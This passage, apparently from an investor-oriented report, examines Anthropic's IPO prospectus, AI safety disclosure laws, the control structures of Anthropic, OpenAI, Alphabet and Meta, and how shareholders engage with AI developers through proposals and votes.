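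The amendment also put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion. The comparison exaggerates the burden, because the payments are spread over about two decades and revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. But Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. An investor who wants to know whether Anthropic could afford to postpone a release would learn more from these figures than from the passages about humanity.

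### Does the prospectus play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, mostly as a routine matter. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

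People at Anthropic have been much blunter elsewhere. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, although he considers the risk from current models low. Mowshowitz is right about the tone, because "Concerns have been raised" is a weak summary of those views.

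That doesn't mean Anthropic broke the law. The estimates were public, so they were already part of the total mix of information available to investors. A prospectus also concerns the risk of losing money on one company's shares, and share prices may not reflect the worst catastrophes, as explained earlier. More ordinary failures, such as a banned product, affect the price more.

Mowshowitz's complaint about the business plan matters more to an investor. He reads the filing as a bet on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger worries about this same process. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to do so together.

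On the first day of trading, however, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile if a rival refuses to wait. Investors should give more weight to the prospectus, because the company faces much greater liability if the prospectus is wrong.

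### What other developers disclose

An investor who measured danger by the number of pages a company spends on risk factors would rank SpaceX and Anthropic the wrong way round. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). That is about 15% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic by Ortutay's count, even though SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites. But SpaceX's xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July, while Anthropic came first.

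Established companies tend to write about harms that already lead to lawsuits. Meta's annual report for 2024, for example, lists misinformation, bias and intellectual property claims among the risks of its generative AI. These risks are easier to price than loss of control, and a shareholder who reads only about them may think Meta's models are much safer than Anthropic's.

OpenAI must publish its confidential registration statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until then, investors in its private funding rounds receive whatever information they can negotiate.

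### False and inflated claims about AI

Companies also mislead investors by exaggerating what their AI can do, a practice regulators call AI washing. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million after telling investors that the app's AI completed purchases without human help. Prosecutors allege that the rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

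Investment firms also overstate their use of AI. In 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had done so.

Exaggerated claims about safety are harder to punish than exaggerated claims about what a product can do. Investigators can count how many orders a machine completed, but a boast of having the "strongest safeguards" is hard to prove false. American courts often dismiss such statements as puffery, meaning talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Shareholders can check and sue over a developer's promise to have an outside laboratory test every model before release, but not a promise to "take safety seriously". Securities law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, although analysts need specific ones.

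### Safety reports that investors can use

AI safety laws partly solve this problem by requiring specific documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles it. The EU's AI Act covers more models and applies its strictest duties to those that could cause large-scale harm.

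| Law | What anyone can read | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises risk assessments and outside testing | Reports of serious incidents; assessments of risks from models used inside the company |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Reports of serious incidents, due within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data, and sometimes a summary of the safety documents | Full safety documents; reports of serious incidents |

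The incident reports would be the most valuable documents to an investor, but they stay private. California will publish only an annual summary that doesn't name companies. A pension fund might therefore learn that developers had reported, say, six serious incidents, without knowing whether it owned shares in any of the companies responsible. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish.

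If a developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. An analyst can compare the versions to see whether the company has weakened a promise, then raise the change with its board. She can also check the model reports against the prospectus. If a developer tells investors that outsiders test its models but the latest model report mentions no outside testing, she can ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

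SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only California's attorney general can enforce this ban, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The fine itself won't affect a developer's share price, but a finding that the developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk might.

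### What companies publish without being forced

Most companies that use AI fall outside these laws, so investors depend on what they choose to reveal. The AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation with UNESCO, reviewed nearly 3,000 companies and found that many more had announced an AI strategy than had published evidence of how they govern AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social effects, reviewed 200 large technology companies, and only a minority had published ethical principles for AI.

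Both reviews mainly measure what companies publish. A bank may test its lending software thoroughly and never mention it, and a retailer may publish principles that nobody follows. Missing documents can still help a fund with thousands of holdings decide which companies to question first. The reviews provide little information about AI developers, which make up a tiny part of both samples.

### Does disclosure discipline developers?

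The argument for relying on disclosure is that it informs investors about risk, that informed investors then pay less for riskier companies, and that developers therefore take more care in order to raise money on better terms. Anthropic's offering is a good test of this argument because no company had given such extreme warnings while trying to raise so much money.

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), but ended up offering 980 million at $83. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of these, so the company itself raised about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion total reported in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (NPR, 2026). The banks then used an option to buy more shares, which took the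 total to about $93.5 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

Strong demand doesn't show that buyers ignored the warnings. If an investor thinks a share is worth $120 if all goes well, and sees a 20% chance that a safety failure will halve its value, she values it at 0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $60 = $108. That is $12 less because of the safety risk, but she will still pay $83. To know whether the warnings lowered the price, one would have to know what investors would have paid without them.

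The price range isn't good evidence either, because Anthropic and its banks set it after the risk factors were public, so it may already have included a discount for those risks. Selling above the range shows only that demand was stronger than they had expected.

Investors could also believe every warning and still pay full price, because shareholders would bear only a small part of the worst harms. Much of the danger was also publicly known. Amodei had signed a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and investors who already knew his views had no reason to change their valuation when similar warnings appeared in a prospectus.

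There is some evidence that disclosure affects analysts. In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5. Its analysts evidently thought the document could reveal much more bad news than good. The two sceptical money managers whom Krudy quotes, however, had ordinary financial reasons. Will Hobbs of Brooks Macdonald found the valuation "too rich" given doubts about competition and the size of the market, and Ken Fisher of Fisher Investments thought that better chances to buy often come later. Neither mentioned safety in the remarks Krudy reported, though two people are too few to generalise from.

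Later share prices can't settle the matter. The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). In the invented valuation given earlier, the risk of an escaped AI agent took 0.4% off a developer's value, which is too small a discount to detect among such large swings.

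The claim that developers respond has the least support. A company that has just sold more shares than it planned, at a higher price than it expected, has little financial reason to change its behaviour, whatever its buyers were thinking. In principle the incentive could be large, since a 1% premium for being careful on a valuation of $1.5 trillion is worth $15 billion, which would pay for a great deal of testing. But investors could only reward careful developers if they could tell them from careless ones, and they can't do that by comparing 94 pages of warnings from one company with 38 from another.

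Disclosure may influence developers even when it doesn't affect their share price. Directors sign the registration statement and can be personally liable for what it omits, so they have a reason to ask the safety staff what has gone wrong. Politicians also read the statement. After Anthropic filed, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become intertwined with public markets, according to Direct Message News. She later called on Congress to put safeguards on advanced AI. Such a law would bind developers regardless of how well their shares sell.

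## Who controls an AI developer

An investor who dislikes what a developer discloses would normally turn to voting. In a simple company, someone who owns 10% of the shares receives 10% of the dividends and casts 10% of the votes. But at Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, a small group can make the big decisions even though other people will receive most of the profits.

### Ten votes a share

Dual-class shares let a company sell stock to the public while a few people, usually the founders, keep most of the votes. Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold the Class B shares, which aren't publicly traded.

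In April 2026, Class B made up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares and 58.9% of its votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Class C made up 45% of the shares but carries no votes, so a pension fund that holds only Class C cannot vote. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C, which lets it issue more shares every year without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

Founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta's 2026 annual meeting and 52.9% at Alphabet's, although they owned less than 20% of either company by value. These figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The founders can elect every director and defeat any resolution without other shareholders' votes.

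### What the other shareholders wanted

At both meetings, some shareholders proposed giving every share one vote. The proposals got 26.5% of the vote at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. These totals include the founders' own votes, so they understate support among other shareholders.

This calculation assumes that the founders voted all their shares against the proposals. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so nobody outside the company can check this, but the founders would otherwise have been voting to give up their own control. At Meta, other shareholders hold 39.2% of the votes. If every share was voted, their support was 26.5 divided by 39.2, or about 68%.

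The true figure is higher because some outside shareholders don't vote. Suppose shareholders cast only 90% of Meta's votes (an invented figure). The founders' 60.8% of all votes would then be 67.6% of the votes cast, and the other shareholders would have cast the remaining 32.4%. Support among the others would be 26.5 divided by 32.4, or 82%.

Alphabet's published totals allow a better estimate. There were 14.18 billion votes in existence. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion of them on this proposal, 3.85 billion in favour. The answer depends on whose votes one removes:

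| Votes removed | Turnout | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' | Everyone assumed to vote | 66% |
| The founders' | Votes actually cast | 79% |
| All Class B | Votes actually cast | 96% |

The last row is the estimate in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. It is high because it also excludes the Class B shares held by people other than the founders, and assumes that these holders, who have about 6% of the votes, all voted no. They probably did, since they would lose power too. If they had all voted yes, support among Class A holders would have been 74%. Outside shareholders who voted wanted equal votes by a wide margin on any of these assumptions.

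Excluding Class B votes reverses one other result, the approval of Alphabet's executive pay. Shareholders approved it with 80.75% of the vote, but only an estimated 40.7% of the votes outside Class B were in favour. Alphabet holds this vote every three years, so the next one is in 2029.

Investors still buy such shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Dual-class technology companies that listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. Founders may run companies better when shareholders leave them alone, but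 it is at least as likely that founders can demand control when investors are very eager to buy, as they are with the leading AI developers.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has separated control from profit more completely. Two shares carry most of the power, and neither gives its holder any claim on the company's money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
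| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

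General votes cover nearly everything shareholders decide, except the choice of the trust's directors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". A resolution fails if the founders oppose it, even if every other shareholder supports it.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, less than 2% of the company. Together the seven own about 10%, and these shares also carry votes, so the founders have roughly 55% of general votes or more if they all vote the same way. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but that won't end their control, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% regardless of how many other shares they own or how many new ones Anthropic issues.

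Lichtenberg explains two ways the founders can lose this power. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A resolution with 60% support among Class A holders would then pass with 60% overall. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they can't use votes to speed up a release, though they may still have influence as business partners. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares convert to Class A and gain votes. A sale would therefore give public shareholders more votes, but it would not raise the 49.9% ceiling.

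### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and that the founders' votes decide the other three. Sharma notes that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approvals. Since a board can dismiss a chief executive, the trust could in principle remove Dario Amodei by choosing directors willing to dismiss him.

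Anthropic's trust may find it hard to outvote management. In April 2026, one of the four directors the trust had appointed was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). The other three were not a majority of the board, so to outvote management they would have needed support from a director the trust hadn't chosen, or the trust would have had to replace Daniela Amodei.

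Before the listing, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped design the trust defended this as a "failsafe" in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could judge the arrangement without knowing how large a majority was required, and that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to form one.

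On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right, the power to overrule the trustees now lies mainly with people who work at Anthropic. They may be more committed to its mission than Amazon is, but they are also the people the trust is meant to oversee.

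Outside shareholders can't easily enforce the trust's rules either. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and must keep them until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If, hypothetically, half of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion of shares carried votes, 10% of those shares would cost $75 billion. For comparison, BlackRock, Alphabet's largest disclosed outside shareholder, has only about 6% of the votes there even when Class B shares are excluded. An investor who first bought Anthropic shares in the November offering can't qualify until November 2027.

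The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can also enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold. An ordinary shareholder therefore depends on the trustees or the founders to enforce an agreement between those two groups.

None of these powers settles who decides whether to release a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. The chief executive and a safety officer normally have the final say on risk assessments, but the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger rivals already create. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will be tempted to make that claim.

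The arrangement also depends on who the trustees are. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. They would probably need help to notice that a model was misleading them, though they are well qualified to notice this in a chief executive.

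### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so state officials had a say when it reorganised. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove any of them. It can also veto certain major transactions and any change to the company's stated purpose. None of these powers depends on its 26% stake. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if the holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. But the Foundation chooses the replacements, and those shareholders may dislike them too.

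Before the reorganisation, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee a separate power over releases. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general imposed similar conditions. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, but the committee can overrule Sam Altman, or whoever he designates, if they decide to release a model. If the committee doesn't do its job, the attorneys general can intervene.

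OpenAI's safety committee therefore has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, which would have to work through the board. Its weakness is that the boards of the Foundation and the business are largely made up of the same people. According to Fried and Reiter, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the business's board. The exception is the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, because the attorneys general required the chair to stay off that board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, who attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

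The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, its 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. The money would go to charitable work, not to the directors, but a director who halts a release might also be cutting the budget for curing diseases. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even so, she considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants.

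The attorneys general could also agree to weaken these terms. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. An investor who values the committee's veto should check that it is still in place when the prospectus comes out.

### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

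Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth.

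Courts give directors wide discretion. They uphold a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and didn't do something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Suppose that a board can make a model safer by delaying it for three months, at a cost of $2 billion. Shareholders will probably lose if they sue over the profit lost to a delay, and they will probably also lose if the board releases the model on time and they sue over the danger. For most purposes, then, the legal form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to.

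On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and bars them from considering shareholders' money. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction and must still balance shareholders' money against other interests on these issues.

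Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests properly. A person who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud may have other claims against a developer, but she can't sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. At a private company such as OpenAI, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at the valuation it is seeking. For listed companies such as Anthropic, SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets* gives an alternative threshold of $2 million, which many pension funds could easily meet.

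Shareholders who can sue may have little reason to. Directors without a conflict of interest usually pay no damages even if they lose, because charters such as OpenAI's protect them. A fund with $2 million of Anthropic shares can ask a judge whether the board balanced its duties, but it is unlikely to win and can expect no damages if it does. To ask a judge whether anyone has broken the trust agreement, the fund would need partners with tens of billions of dollars in shares.

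### Does insulation from shareholders make a developer safer?

The case for insulating directors from shareholders starts from the difference between a developer's losses from an accident and everyone else's. In the valuation given earlier, a better test environment cost less than the losses it spared outsiders, but more than it saved the developer. Shareholders who care only about that company's profit would want the board to refuse it, but directors whom they can't remove are free to pay for it.

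Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives much the same reason for the trust. Anthropic wanted directors who would balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures" where its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Because the trustees own no shares, they don't personally lose money if a release is late.

This argument is stronger for the trust than for the founders. At the offering price, each Anthropic founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders may well care more about safety than about the money, most of which they have promised to give away, but the Class F share does not require them to, and it protects their preferences either way.

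Outside shareholders can also be more careful than founders. A universal owner might want a safeguard that a founder refuses to pay for, because the harm would fall on the owner's other holdings. At Meta, that owner would lose the vote even if every other outside shareholder agreed. Founders control both Alphabet and Meta through shares carrying ten votes each, yet in July the Future of Life Institute gave Alphabet's Google DeepMind a C for safety and Meta a D+. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but the grades suggest that the attitudes of the people in control matter more than how firmly they hold control.

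The case against insulating guardians is that nobody can correct them. Fried and Reiter call guardians such as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation "agents without principals". Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, and may harm their own cause as well as the investors.

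Their main example is an ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's social mission to an independent board that chose its own members. In July 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it thought that selling there conflicted with the mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently. The board had angered investors and got the opposite of what it wanted. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper discusses.)

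Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as a second case. Two failures are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's had run quietly under the same arrangement for about 20 years. The narrower lesson for AI is that a board may have the legal right to give an order, but staff can resign, partners can withdraw, and an owner can find a way round it. For example, OpenAI's safety committee could halt a model and still fail if the researchers took the work to a competitor.

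A single cautious company may also achieve little, since rivals can take the business it turns down. Fried and Reiter therefore warn regulators not to count on companies to install such guardians voluntarily. Full shareholder control wouldn't solve the problem of rivals, because shareholders can't make a rival slow down unless they own it too.

Abolishing special shares would not necessarily put more cautious people in charge. If Alphabet gave every share one vote, its outside shareholders, including the big index managers, would outvote the founders. Those shareholders favor equal voting by a wide margin, but none of this year's AI proposals at Alphabet would have reached 40% even if Class B votes were excluded.

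## Engaging with companies and voting shares

Investors who can't outvote a founder can still try to persuade one. A stewardship team usually starts with the cheapest method and moves to a stronger one if the company ignores it:

1. Publish what it expects of companies.
2. Ask a company privately to change something.
3. Ask together with other investors.
4. File a shareholder proposal, or vote for someone else's.
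5. Vote against the directors responsible.
6. Sell the shares.

### Published expectations

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, published its expectations on AI in 2023. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, holds boards accountable for AI and calls for outsiders to verify AI systems and audit them regularly. It also asks companies to explain how their systems "align with human values and intent". Legal & General (L&G), a British asset manager, issued a shorter list the same year, asking each company to name the director or committee responsible for AI and to train the board on AI risks at least once a year.

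L&G's requests are much easier to check than a request that models align with human values, which no developer can yet fully show. An analyst can find out in a minute whether a company has named a director.

Publishing a document is also the only way to reach every company in a very large portfolio. Norway's wealth fund held shares in nearly 9,000 companies in 2024. That year its governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, told Reuters that boards still needed to learn a lot about AI (Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024)).

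The table compares these two documents with the voting policies of three pension funds, using the texts in *AI Stewardship in Motion*.

| Investor | Main requests | What can trigger a vote against a director |
|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank | Board accountability; independent checks and audits; attention to harm to society | Not stated in its AI document |
| L&G | A named director or committee; yearly training; outside assessments considered for high-risk AI | Not stated in its AI document |
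| Railpen | Accountability for social and environmental effects along the whole AI supply chain | "Egregious social impact" combined with inadequate governance |
| San Francisco | An internal framework that covers ethics; disclosure of the board's role | Material harm to shareholders from poor oversight or management of AI |
| Vermont | Disclosure of the board's role, including how it handles bias and fairness | Material effects on shareholders from poor oversight or management of AI |

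None of the five texts covers who can stop a release, which was the first of Sharma's tests for a developer. They suit a bank or a retailer better than an AI developer such as Anthropic. Even so, these investors are ahead of most. *AI Stewardship in Motion*, published in February 2026 by Majority Action, an American group that campaigns on shareholder voting, found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies.

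### Asking privately

Allianz Global Investors' *Responsible AI* describes two of the conversations about AI that the asset manager has held with companies since 2025. An American financial firm had talked about its AI projects on earnings calls without explaining how it approved them. When Allianz asked, the firm explained the whole process, including which decisions only a person may make. A European software company had two bodies overseeing AI, and Allianz pressed it to report more about how it governed the technology. The company welcomed the suggestion, though this did not commit it to reporting more.

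The California State Teachers' Retirement System, one of the largest American pension funds, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 to understand how AI was affecting jobs. Talks like these mostly inform the investor. They may also change what companies do, but outsiders can't tell, because investors rarely name the company or report what happened next.

Federated Hermes concentrates on small and medium-sized software companies, partly because their managers are easier to meet. That is a sensible use of a small team's time, but it takes the team away from the companies that build the most powerful models.

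### The coalition on ethical AI

A company may find it harder to ignore many investors acting together than one. In 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance convened a group of investors to ask companies about AI. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition has grown from 32 investors to 64, who together manage $11.3 trillion. Another 14 members are civil society groups. Amundi, Boston Common Asset Management, Candriam and Fidelity International lead the investors. Most of the investors are European, and BlackRock and Vanguard are not members.

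At first the coalition wanted companies only to publish ethical principles for AI. Since 2024 it has made four requests:

- Publish principles that guide how the company develops, uses or buys AI.
- Set up strong governance and oversight of AI.
- Show how the company applies the principles to particular products and services.
- Assess how its AI affects people, and especially their human rights in high-risk uses.

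Its longer list of suggested questions for coalition members also includes whether a company's AI committee can veto a product.

Members contacted 76 companies, of which 52 replied and 31 agreed to a meeting. The number of meetings is the better measure of dialogue, because a bare acknowledgement counts as a reply. Telecoms companies were among the most willing, with 15 of 20 agreeing to discuss their AI practices. Among the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft took an active part. Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge the letters, and Meta didn't respond. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private at the time, weren't on the list. The coalition has therefore had little contact with most of the leading American developers.

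### Can the coalition take credit?

The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that 19 of the 44 companies on the coalition's first list published their first AI principles within a year and a half. The reported success rate is impressive but hard to reconcile with the Alliance's other figures. Among all 200 companies it reviews, the number with AI principles also rose by 19, from 33 in 2021 to 52 in September 2023. If all 19 were on the coalition's list, hardly any of the other 156 companies can have published their first principles in that time.

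In an earlier account, *Companies are being asked for bigger commitments regarding ethical AI*, the World Benchmarking Alliance attributes the 19 new sets of principles to companies "evaluated in" its benchmark, meaning the full 200. This is probably the accurate version, but it doesn't specify how many of the 19 the coalition had contacted.

The timing also makes the coalition's effect look smaller. The coalition launched its campaign in September 2022, and the total had reached 44 by early 2023. Large companies seldom draft and approve a new policy in a few months, so work on some of those principles had probably begun before the campaign. Technology companies also had other reasons to publish principles, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

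The better evidence of the coalition's influence comes from some companies that privately told members investor pressure had prompted or accelerated their decision. They had little to gain from inventing this, although companies have some reason to flatter their shareholders. The coalition probably brought some publications forward, but finding out how many would require comparing the companies it contacted with similar ones it did not.

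Principles are also the easiest of the four requests to meet. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that by January 2026, 77 of the 200 companies had them, only six more than in September 2024, and 24 explained how they governed AI internally. On the fourth request, it found no company that had shown evidence of a comprehensive human rights assessment of its AI.

Investors have a stronger claim to credit for an earlier change at Microsoft. A group of shareholders objected that government agencies were using some of the company's products to violate human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, and asked for an independent assessment. Microsoft agreed, hired human rights experts at the law firm Foley Hoag, and published their findings and recommendations. However, the assessment didn't oblige Microsoft to stop selling any products.

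### How a shareholder proposal works

If talking fails, a shareholder can put the request to all the others. The SEC's Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, requires an American company to include qualifying proposals in the voting materials it sends to shareholders. Without the rule, the proposer might have to pay to contact millions of people. It works like this:

1. The shareholder must have owned at least $25,000 of the shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three.
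2. She sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words, several months before the annual meeting.
3. The company can print the proposal, persuade her to withdraw it, or exclude it on one of the grounds in the rule, for example that it deals with ordinary business.
4. If the company prints the proposal, the board normally adds its reasons for opposing it, and shareholders vote.

Under the one-year minimum, anyone who first bought Anthropic shares in its offering will miss the company's 2027 annual meeting.

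The result of a vote on a shareholder proposal is usually advisory, but companies can feel pressure to take it seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). A board that ignores a request backed by 40% of shareholders may face votes against its directors the following year.

The rule also lets a company exclude a proposal on the same subject as an earlier one if the most recent vote fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5% if the subject has been voted on once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. These thresholds are much harder to reach where founders hold most of the votes. At Meta, where the founders hold 60.8% of the votes, a proposal needs about 38% of everyone else's votes to reach 15% of the total, if every share votes.

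### The record at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Average support for AI proposals at these three companies was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The number of proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026. These are the results that Glass Lewis singles out:

| Request | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
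| Similar request | Alphabet | – | 7.4% |
| Similar request | Meta | – | 6.9% |
| Report on the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Same request | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | – | 3.7% |
| Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon | – | 0.001% |

A proposal about emissions had the best result of 2026, but the data proposal probably had the most support once the founders' votes are set aside. The data proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, so investors on the left are not the only ones worried about AI. Alphabet and Meta could still exclude it in 2027 under the limit on repeats, because it has now had two votes at each company and fell short of 15% both times.

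Glass Lewis attributes the weakest results to the proposals themselves. It argues that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that telling a board which committee should oversee AI doesn't meet that standard. *AI Stewardship in Motion* instead emphasises pressure on investors. American investors face narrower readings of fiduciary duty and political scrutiny of anything that looks like ESG, so a manager may vote against a proposal it would have supported in 2023.

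The evidence favours the first explanation for the fall in average support between 2025 and 2026. Investors gave the repeated requests about the same support as before, which they wouldn't have done if they had turned against AI proposals in general. The weak new proposals pulled the average down. If there were exactly ten proposals in 2026, the eight left after removing the two weakest averaged 9.0%, not far below the previous year's 9.8%.

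Even very unpopular proposals usually get 1% or more, so Amazon's 0.001% suggests that most shareholders never had the chance to vote for the idea. If so, the figure shouldn't be included in the average.

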